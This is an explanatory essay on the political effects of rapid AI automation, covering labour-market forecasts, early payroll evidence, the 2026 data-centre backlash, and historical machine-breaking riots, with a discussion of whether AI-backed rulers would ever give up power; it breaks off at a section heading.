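# Political upheaval during rapid AI automation, and whether rulers with AI would give up power

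## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that firms used to pay people to do, and a number of researchers expect it to do far more soon. Rapid automation means that AI and robots take over a large share of paid work within years rather than generations. It raises two political questions. What unrest, realignment of parties or loss of rights would follow among people whose work employers no longer pay for? And would people whose power is backed by AI, especially authoritarian rulers, ever give up that power?

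The two questions belong together, although the first looks like one for labour economists and the second like one for students of dictatorship. Automation could give people a grievance and also take away their means of acting on it. Dockers can leave ships unloaded, clerks can leave pensions unpaid, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that needs them has to listen to them a little. Once a machine unloads the ships, the docker is probably angrier than before and has less to threaten with.

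So the order in which AI replaces office workers and security forces matters a great deal, even if a country ends up with the same machines either way. Suppose AI replaces its office workers in year three, while the army and police depend on human recruits until year ten. For seven years, the people who lost their jobs have relatives in uniform, and the government has good reason to bargain. If drones and surveillance software instead replace the recruits in year three and the office workers lose their jobs in year ten, the government has little left to fear from their anger. In a worse version of the first case, the government bargains in year four and breaks the bargain in year eleven, when it no longer needs the recruits.

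*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast AI progress would demand of institutions, makes a similar argument about timing. It says that agreements to share power after the arrival of AI that outperforms most skilled adults at non-physical work are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Technology would speed up, but human deliberation and fixed institutional calendars mostly would not. The paper compares this to the technical change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who are awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moved ten times faster, a four-year term of office would span what used to be forty years of change. Many people dispute the tenfold forecast, but the case for working on agreements beforehand requires only that technology change faster than constitutions do.

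### Tasks, jobs and the labour share

Automating a task means having a machine do one piece of work, while automating a job means having machines do enough of the pieces that nobody needs the person. Software that matches invoices to payments automates a task, and the bookkeeper who used to do it may spend the afternoon chasing late payers instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same difference inside an AI company. It gives success rates for the company's AI agents (programs that carry out many-step work on their own) on different parts of its research. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher who does all three can hand off the monitoring but still has a job, because the agents usually fail at the other two.

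The labour share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to people as pay for work, rather than to owners as profit, rent or interest. If a bakery has €100,000 left after buying flour and electricity, and pays €65,000 in wages, its labour share is 65%. If the owner installs an automated line that produces the same amount of bread with one baker on €25,000, the labour share falls to 25%.

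The labour share also bears on the second question. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports from research on why democracies arise that when the gap between rich and poor is wider, the poor are likely to vote for more redistribution, so the rich have more to lose by letting them vote. A falling labour share could therefore give those in power more to lose by giving it up, just as more people demand that they do.

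### Leverage, coalitions and promises

Leverage is what people can withhold from a ruler to force a concession, such as labour, taxes, military service or obedience. A restaurant's cooks have leverage on a busy Saturday evening when nobody is available to replace them, but much less if the owner can reheat frozen meals. Von Knebel's review gives historical examples. Governments that needed mass armies found them easier to raise when they extended political rights to the men they called up. Governments that needed money for wars had to raise taxes, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return. Employers in the late nineteenth century came to depend on educated workers, although von Knebel doubts that this influenced any single factory owner very much, since the benefits of schooling come decades later and go mostly to others.

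These kinds of leverage might not all disappear at the same time. A state could stop needing clerks long before it stops needing soldiers, or still need people's taxes after it no longer needs them to fight.

An autocracy is a regime whose citizens cannot remove its rulers through a fair election. It may still hold elections, but its rulers can keep winning them by, for example, choosing who counts the ballots.

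Even an autocrat depends on a winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler must keep to stay in office. The chairman of a football club with a seven-member board needs the support of four members, and protests by thirty thousand fans threaten his position only if they worry one of those four. In a dictatorship the coalition might be a few dozen generals, relatives and security chiefs, while in a democracy it includes millions of voters. Much of the argument about AI and autocracy is about whether a ruler could shrink this group, and how far.

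A commitment problem arises when nobody believes a promise because its maker will later have both the motive and the power to break it. Imagine a firm that asks its staff to train the software that will replace them, and promises to go on paying them for life afterwards. The managers may mean it. The staff will still ask what happens in the year after the software works, when the firm has stopped needing anything from them, and without a contract that a court would enforce they have no good answer. Governments have faced the same doubt from soldiers. On one account that von Knebel cites, rulers extended the vote because it was the most credible way to commit themselves to rewarding people who risked their lives in war. A pledge of future benefits depends on the ruler's goodwill, whereas voters can punish a ruler who forgets. (Whether they still can when the ruler no longer needs their labour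 or their service is a large part of what people now argue about.)

Lock-in is a political order so secure that no one inside or outside it can change it any longer. Everyday examples are imperfect. For instance, a village hall's deed may forbid any change to its rules without the consent of the founder's descendants, but a court can set the deed aside. No court could overrule a locked-in state, no internal opposition could defeat it, and no foreign power could force it to change. Lasting a long time is not enough to count as lock-in, since many dynasties lasted for centuries and then fell within a few years.

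### What counts as yielding power

Yielding power means accepting rules under which one can lose office or be overruled, and keeping to them. Keeping to the rules is harder than accepting them, since almost anyone can accept rules before they apply.

Giving up power takes four main forms. A ruler can leave office, as a president does after losing an election. A ruler can widen the vote, which leaves the current government in place but changes who may dismiss it. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, is supposed to have described his aim as "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A ruler can accept courts and limits, staying in office while judges strike down decrees. And a ruler, or a company, can share control of AI, so that other people can inspect the most capable systems, veto certain uses of them or run equivalents of their own. *Preparing for the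 Intelligence Explosion* proposes something like this on a large scale, with data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries and access to leading AI open to many parties.

A ruler can do one of these without the others. A king may accept an elected parliament and keep the throne. A president who retires and installs his son has left office without yielding, because he could not have lost at any point. AI gives new importance to the case of a leader who grants everyone the vote but keeps sole control of the systems that run the police and the tax office. If that leader lost an election, the winner could govern only with the leader's permission.

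### Who would have to yield

Autocrats are the most obvious holders of AI-backed power, and they have the most to fear from giving it up, since a fallen dictator may face prison or death. Elected leaders hold power for a limited term, under rules they did not write. The question for them is whether they would still follow those rules if AI let them govern without the officials who might refuse an illegal order.

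Officers, meaning the commanders of armies, police forces and intelligence services, can remove a ruler or protect one from removal because they command the people who carry the weapons. If AI replaces those people, an officer might gain a force that never mutinies, or might discover that the ruler can give it orders directly.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the heads of AI companies and politicians are likely to have the most power over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The company heads govern no territory, and boards, investors and governments can overrule them to some degree, but their position has no close historical precedent.

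A case from late 2026 shows how much outside scrutiny a company can accept without yielding in the strict sense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR published its report on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, and company policies still determine whether groups like METR get access. Anthropic accepted more scrutiny than it had to, but it kept the power to end that scrutiny.

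### The pace in late 2026

How long people keep their leverage depends on how fast AI's abilities grow and how fast employers adopt it. The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mainly software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that leading models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

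*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal relies on an account in The Information, so these figures are third-hand and deserve some caution. As part of the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

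Data from work inside companies give much shorter times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These times are shorter than METR's partly because the success rate is stricter, and partly because METR bases its task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, when a specialist can finish many of the tasks far faster. But even when both use the 80% success rate, Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold, which seems too large to explain away.

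OpenAI's figures fall between the two extremes. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46%. That is too low for an employer to replace a worker with an agent, but it may be high enough for three people to supervise agents doing the work of ten.

The pace could quicken. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate from METR's visit: by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR credited most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check this because the key evidence is redacted.

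Adoption by firms is slower, and the figures are easier to misread. Every two weeks, the United States Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September, but that figure appears to come from the payments company Ramp and probably describes a different set of firms.

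A firm can answer yes in the Census survey whether AI drafted one advertisement or runs its whole claims department. None of these figures measures job losses, and forecasters who look at the same trends disagree over whether to expect open unrest or gradual adjustment. Later results will also need careful interpretation, because an executive order led the Bureau to reword its question from 19 October 2026 to ask whether firms use "Super Intelligence".

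### Four views

Some writers expect citizens to gradually lose influence over the state as AI replaces them in the economy and in government, without anyone seizing power. Others expect rulers equipped with AI to keep power permanently, because they would no longer need the many people who can now refuse to help them. A more hopeful group thinks that rulers who feel secure and have wealth to spare might share power, since they would lose little by doing so. Some scholars of past reforms argue that rulers concede only when someone can threaten them, so the outcome would depend on whether anyone still could.

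## Open unrest or gradual adjustment: two forecasts

Any of those four outcomes would follow some years in which employers are still replacing workers, and the displaced workers still have votes, savings and relatives in the army. Some forecasters expect severe unrest in those years, meaning mass strikes, riots or political violence rather than ordinary election upsets. Others expect something closer to the arrival of the computer, which displaced typists without bringing down governments.

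Much of this disagreement is about speed. In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, Robusto (2025) contrasts most economists, who projected manageable change like that brought by earlier technologies, with leading AI developers, who forecast systems that could outperform people at virtually every task as soon as 2027. An economist who came to believe the developers' dates would probably start to worry about unrest too.

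### Why job losses might bring severe unrest

The argument begins with how slowly people change occupation. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk with software. She could retrain as an electrician, but that takes years, and employers need to be hiring electricians when she finishes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), measured how often Americans made such moves between 2010 and 2019. Of the unemployed people from management, professional, sales and office jobs (which the paper calls cognitive occupations) who found new work, 19% found it outside that group. For managers and professionals, the figure was only about 10%. Those were also ordinary years, when a clerk leaving office work had few competitors. If insurers, banks and law firms all shed clerks at once, the clerks will compete with one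 another, and the number looking for work will grow for as long as offices release people faster than other employers hire them.

Many of the people in that queue would be good at politics. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, including most of those who know how to draft a petition, brief a journalist or sue a government agency.

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study why states break down, argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when ordinary people's incomes stagnate while the number of people who expect high positions outgrows the number of positions. He calls this surplus "elite overproduction". The people who miss out have ambition, education and contacts, and some of them turn against the established order and lead angry members of the public who would otherwise lack leaders. In Turchin's account the surplus builds up over decades,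 but AI could produce one quickly by removing the positions. For example, if a city has 1,000 law graduates a year and 800 trainee posts, 200 graduates miss out. If AI cuts the posts to 300, 700 miss out.

How far to trust this is hard to judge. Turchin predicted in 2010 that instability in the United States would grow towards a peak around 2020, and it did grow, but that is one success in a year that also had a pandemic. His leaders also need followers. In the most extreme future that Korinek and colleagues model, cognitive workers lose pay while wages in all other occupations end up a third higher than they would have been without AI. A redundant lawyer who tried to recruit builders would be talking to people enjoying the best pay rises of their lives. (The model leaves out advances in robotics, so the builders' luck might not last.)

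In the same scenario, owners of capital receive 81% more income than they would have without AI, while total pay from work hardly changes. Some of those owners are among the most famous people in the world, which makes them easier to organise against than anonymous foreign competitors. A government could tax them and compensate the losers, but according to Brookings, no level of American government appears to have a plan for this. The paper's three scenarios look alike until 2027, so a legislature that waited for clear evidence of which one was unfolding would have about two years to act before the extreme results projected for 2030.

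All of this depends on how quickly the jobs are lost. If the same losses took thirty years, many of the clerks would retire, their children would train for something else, and Turchin's surplus of graduates would have time to shrink.

### What the scenarios assume

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and the headline results depend on a few guesses. To estimate AI's effect on unemployment, their model divides work into tasks and each task into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance. The share of all instances done with AI is the share of work that AI can handle, multiplied by the share of that work people use it for. The paper puts these at 14% and 10% for mid-2026, so AI takes part in about 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario they reach 50% and 60% by the start of 2030, which gives 30% of all work,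 or nearly half of all cognitive work. The effect on unemployment then depends on how often AI replaces the worker rather than helping, and how many new tasks for people appear as old ones go.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
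| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The often-repeated "one in five" comes from the extreme scenario. AI's share of work would have to double about every nine or ten months to rise from 1.4% to that level by 2030. The time horizons METR measures have been doubling faster than that, but they reflect what AI can do on test tasks, while the scenario depends on employers putting AI to work.

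The figure of 17.9% also depends on whether firms cut pay or cut staff. The model assumes that half of any gap between actual wages and the wage at which everyone could find work closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6%, but cognitive pay would fall by more than 42%. If wages hardly moved, unemployment would reach 24%. The political effects would differ, because pay cuts would give nearly every office worker the same grievance and leave them colleagues to share it with, while under layoffs a minority would lose all their pay and the majority would hope to keep their jobs.

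The model leaves out politics entirely, along with some things that would make matters worse, such as shopkeepers losing their jobs because laid-off workers spend less. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, is an economist at Anthropic, which sells AI, though it is hard to say in which direction that would bias the results.

*AI 2040: Plan A* gives a far more drastic figure, with only 8% of Americans still in paid work by 2036–37. The small forecasting group behind it, AI Futures Project, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction in its *AI 2040* announcement. Its authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario depends on a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down, and even then the economy grows by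 about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s. A citizens' dividend replaces lost wages and more than covers people's material needs.

The 8% figure assumes that a dividend already gives people enough income, so it is not a forecast of mass poverty. Without the dividend, the same figure would describe a catastrophe. Kokotajlo still expects major political change. He thinks today's factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt", and that people in 2037 would fight over very different things.

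Other forecasts are much milder. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expect total American employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, whereas official projections have it growing by about 3%. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports on a survey that asked economists to suppose that AI advances as quickly as some in Silicon Valley predict. Even then, the result was about 10 million people leaving the labour force by 2050. That is a great many people, but politicians would have more than twenty years to respond.

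### Why the economy might adjust

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between what AI methods can do, the products that companies build from them, and the reorganisation of workplaces around those products, which usually takes longest. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading scans has to test it on its own patients, retrain its radiologists, settle who is liable for a missed tumour and persuade insurers to pay. A better model would not speed up much of that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, with more and more people supervising AI systems.

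Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite electricity as a precedent, because electric motors took over in factories only gradually, as firms redesigned their layouts and production processes around them. AI is easier to adopt in some ways, since a firm can subscribe to it in an afternoon. But the Census Bureau's count of firms using AI overstates how much work they do with it, which is why Korinek and colleagues start by assuming that people use AI for only a tenth of the work it could handle.

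Adjustment also needs new work for people to move into. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by Autor and others that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Esposito and Zhang's own evidence shows that new firms accounted for all net job growth as computers spread, so someone looking only at older employers would have thought computers were destroying work. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of payroll employees.

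In their model, the loss of work depends heavily on how quickly AI makes firms more efficient. A sudden improvement cuts hours of paid work by 4.6% immediately. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by about 0.25% and recover in about seven years. The sudden loss is roughly eighteen times larger because new products and growing firms take time to create jobs.

There are reasons for caution. When Esposito and Zhang compare industries, those more exposed to automation clearly lost jobs at older firms in the early 1980s, but the later gains at new firms are smaller than their margin of error. Both researchers also work at micro1, an AI company. A more basic worry is that AI might do the new tasks as well. A typist's daughter could become a web designer because computers could not design websites, but AI may learn each new trade before her own son does. Korinek and colleagues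 note an earlier estimate that new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, then about half as fast until 2017. In their extreme scenario, no new tasks appear.

Transfers could make up for missing jobs. In the extreme scenario, transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would keep their income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. The United States already spends about that much on Social Security and Medicare combined, but Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for creating transfers this large in response to a new technology. They add that compensation after past displacements mostly did not happen on its own.

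Compensating workers could be harder to afford if AI turns out to be mediocre. Korinek and colleagues consider a case in which AI replaces workers readily but raises output only modestly, and investors are slow to supply new capital. GDP ends up 7.2% higher, and protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain. Getting the winners to give up that much would be much harder for a government than compensating workers during a boom. Slow AI progress may therefore not bring a calm transition if AI is mediocre at the jobs it takes over.

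### What payrolls show so far

The most frequently cited study of AI's effect on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same employers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI language models could plausibly do, then compared employment in the more and less exposed occupations for each age group.

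They found no widespread job losses overall. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Among people aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left young people's employment in the more exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly created the gap among young people by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

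Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Following a fixed set of surviving firms also has a cost, because it misses the new employers where Esposito and Zhang would expect new work to appear. (The authors say their results hold when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but also that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.)

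Other economists offer different explanations. David Deming of Harvard says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies have become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment. Employ America points out that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when graduates' advantage in the job market had already been eroding for years. EPI's *Class of 2026* finds rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

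These objections are stronger against the early part of the gap than against the recent part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall is not a correction of an earlier boom. The gap has also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, long after interest rates peaked. Remote work would not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate. AI probably explains some of the gap among young workers, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

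The wider labour market shows little sign of trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on it, although Anthropic's chief executive has warned of large job losses. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. Esposito and Zhang found no connection between exposure to AI and jobs gained or lost at American workplaces up to early 2026. They point out that their model predicts this result at the current pace of adoption, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

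The losses so far have been jobs that employers never offered, which matters for politics. Someone who loses a job has former colleagues with the same complaint and sometimes a union. A 23-year-old who sends off eighty applications has no employer to strike against, and she cannot know whether AI, remote work or an ordinary slow year is to blame. But she is also the kind of disappointed graduate Turchin writes about.

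### What people have been angry about

The strongest political reaction to AI in the United States has been against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. It began with electricity bills. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's main utility, after six increases in two years had brought a typical household's bill to an average of $175 a month. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that proposals for new data centres had already upset communities there. In June 2026, the president of the Utah Senate, who had championed an AI campus north of the Great Salt Lake, lost his party's primary by 43% to 34%. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that residents feared for their water and the grid.

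Opposition to data centres became a national issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. Democrats won Congress and flipped at least five governorships. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that more than $380 million was spent on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt approvals of new data centres, was elected governor of Texas. Towns and counties also voted on data centres directly. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the industry won one of 41 local measures in ten states, though other trackers count differently. In Trenton, Ohio, neighbours gathered signatures for a ban on data centres above a certain size, and 80% of voters approved it.

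These results may not be the start of a revolt against AI taking jobs, although some campaigners read them that way. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centers stand for people's fear "about being replaced by AI", as well as for rising energy prices and corrupt technology oligarchs. Alex Roark of the American Innovation Policy Forum told Broadband Breakfast that the real objection was to a few people holding so much power. Either could be right, but both lead policy groups with views of their own, and neither offers a way to check these explanations.

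The polls give better evidence for more ordinary grievances. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 72% named environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Their outlet campaigns against the industry, so it had little reason to play down other kinds of anger. Keith Durkin, whose university polled Ohio in October, told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that worries about electric bills and the grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

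Dislike of AI itself is also part of the opposition to data centres. Most voters think AI does more harm than good, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) finds that those voters oppose having a data centre in their community, while people who expect AI to help society are more open to one. But "harm" could mean lost jobs, unsafe systems or what chatbots do to children. The NBC exit poll is also ambiguous because it treats AI and data centres as one subject, so it doesn't distinguish a programmer's fear for her job from a rancher's fear for his well. In that poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House, yet the topic came last of five issues, well behind corruption and the cost of living.

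The evidence is therefore strongest for anger about bills and water, followed by a general distrust of AI and its owners. Anger about jobs is surely present, but it is hard to separate out in any of these numbers, roughly as expected when few people have yet lost a job to AI. Data centres may also attract complaints that began elsewhere, because a town can refuse a data centre but has no vote on chatbots.

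These elections offer some evidence for both forecasts. Those who expect adjustment can argue that politicians reacted early and through normal channels. In about a year, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, went from promising to make his state the "epicenter of AI development" to announcing a halt to new permits, and he still lost. Those who expect unrest can answer that the winning policies would not provide an income to an accountant who has lost her job. A moratorium might only slow the construction of AI capacity, and some analysts think projects will simply move to other states. The campaigns did show that voters have leverage that does not depend on their work, because AI companies need land, water, electricity and permits, and voters can withhold all of these in a country where local votes are binding.

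### What would tell the forecasts apart

Unemployment in exposed occupations is the obvious indicator to watch. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had not seen unemployment double from 3% to 6% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, a change they said their method would clearly detect. An ordinary recession could also cause such a doubling, so a comparison with jobs that AI hardly affects is more useful. Even if unemployment does not rise sharply, the optimists could still be wrong, because in the substantial scenario unemployment among all cognitive workers reaches only 4.5% by 2030.

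Dismissals of experienced staff would be more alarming than a fall in junior hiring. People in their forties have mortgages, and they are supposed to benefit from the present arrangement, in which AI does the junior work and makes senior judgement more valuable. How long they take to find new work would matter as much as how many are dismissed. In a survey of 10,980 American adults by Korinek and colleagues, respondents were told that a normal job search takes about three months, and they typically expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight. If the real figure stays near three, people are moving into other work.

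Signs of adjustment would appear later and in other places. Payroll statistics immediately show the jobs lost when a call centre closes but may take years to show jobs at firms that do not yet exist, so Esposito and Zhang warn that early figures will exaggerate the losses even if things are going well. They suggest watching applications to start businesses, which recent studies find have risen by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can help with founding a company. If most of those firms still have no workers besides their founder after four or five years, the case for adjustment will be much weaker.

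The labour share would show whether the gains are going to owners. In the substantial scenario it falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980. A drop of that size with no new taxes or transfers would support the fourth step of the unrest argument, that governments react too late.

Political anger about jobs would be easiest to identify in places without data centres. People in a city with cheap electricity and no plans for a data centre have little reason to be angry about bills. If laid-off office workers there began to vote or march together, and electricians and nurses joined them despite rising wages in their own jobs, their anger would be about jobs and much harder to settle with a zoning rule.

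## What machines and job losses did to politics in the past

Workers have fought over lost jobs many times. In 1768 sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill at Limehouse, in east London, claiming that it had taken their work, and in 1779 crowds rioted against machinery in Lancashire. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) recount this history in *Political machinery* as background to a study of the 2016 American election. They argue that people who lose out to a machine, and get nothing from the market in return, will turn to politics with whatever means they have. English labourers before 1832 mostly smashed machines and set fires, while factory workers in the last thirty years have mostly voted. In the worst years of the 1930s, some people who had lost everything seem to have taken no political action.

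### The Luddites and the army

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where stocking-makers smashed the knitting frames of employers who undercut the usual rates. In Yorkshire, men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand attacked the frames that could do the same work, and in Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms. The Luddites signed their threats in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed.

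They had reason to be angry. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages rose by 14% and working hours by about 20%, according to the estimates that Frey and colleagues prefer. Some economic historians put wage growth higher, but few dispute that hand-loom weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence as power looms spread.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and judges at York had seventeen men hanged the following January. The government also sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, which Frey and colleagues note was a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsula to fight Napoleon's forces in 1808. They think the Luddites achieved nothing except making the government deploy so many soldiers. Ministers thought machines were vital to British trade, and almost none of the people breaking them could vote.

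The Luddite riots are weaker evidence that machines cause unrest than their fame suggests. War had closed export markets and bread was expensive, so weavers in 1812 had reasons to riot besides the power loom. To separate the effect of machines from that of hunger, a researcher would need to know where the machines were and find places that had fewer of them for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

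Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found such places in the English countryside of 1830. Threshing (beating grain loose from its husks) was the main winter job for farm labourers and provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker thresh about five times as much grain, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. From 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers bought more of them.

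In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and over the next two years about 3,000 followed across 45 counties. According to two researchers quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), labourers burned farmhouses, drove out the overseers who administered poor relief, and sent landlords threatening letters signed by the mythical Captain Swing. Machines were their main targets, and they attacked 514 of them in the second half of 1830 alone.

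In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth mapped these riots across 9,674 parishes, the small local districts of the time. They located threshing machines using official surveys of agriculture and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as those for farms being sold with a machine. Riots struck 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with one.

That gap could mislead in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have gone without machines, which would make machines look less harmful than they were. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many men to employ that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough. Or some unrecorded local condition might have encouraged both machines and riots.

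Soil type can help test whether threshing machines caused the Swing riots. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Clay parishes would therefore have had fewer machines, for a reason that long predated the riots. If machines caused riots, these parishes should also have had fewer riots. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and less than half as many riots. Before 1830, the clay parishes were no calmer than the others. They also had similar population densities, spending on the poor and shares of land under cereals.

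Caprettini and Voth estimate from the soil comparison that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, while a simple comparison of parishes gives less than 0.4. The larger figure is somewhat doubtful because their list of machines is so incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever advertised one. Each machine on the list may stand for several unrecorded ones, in which case one machine probably caused well under six riots. It is much more certain that machines increased rioting than by how much. That conclusion would be wrong only if wheat-growing parishes had a separate reason to riot in 1830 that they had lacked in earlier decades.

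Machines caused less unrest where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common fields, since a labourer who lost his winter threshing could no longer keep a cow there to get by. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample and they had to use simple comparisons instead.

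The government put down the riots with the army, as it had in 1812. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, although most of the condemned escaped the gallows and many went to Australia as convicts instead. But the labourers may have won more than the Luddites had. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and that patenting there slowed too. The summary of the published article leaves this out, so it is hard to know how much weight it can bear. (The riots may also have helped to bring about the electoral reform of 1832.)

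### Robots and the radical right in Europe

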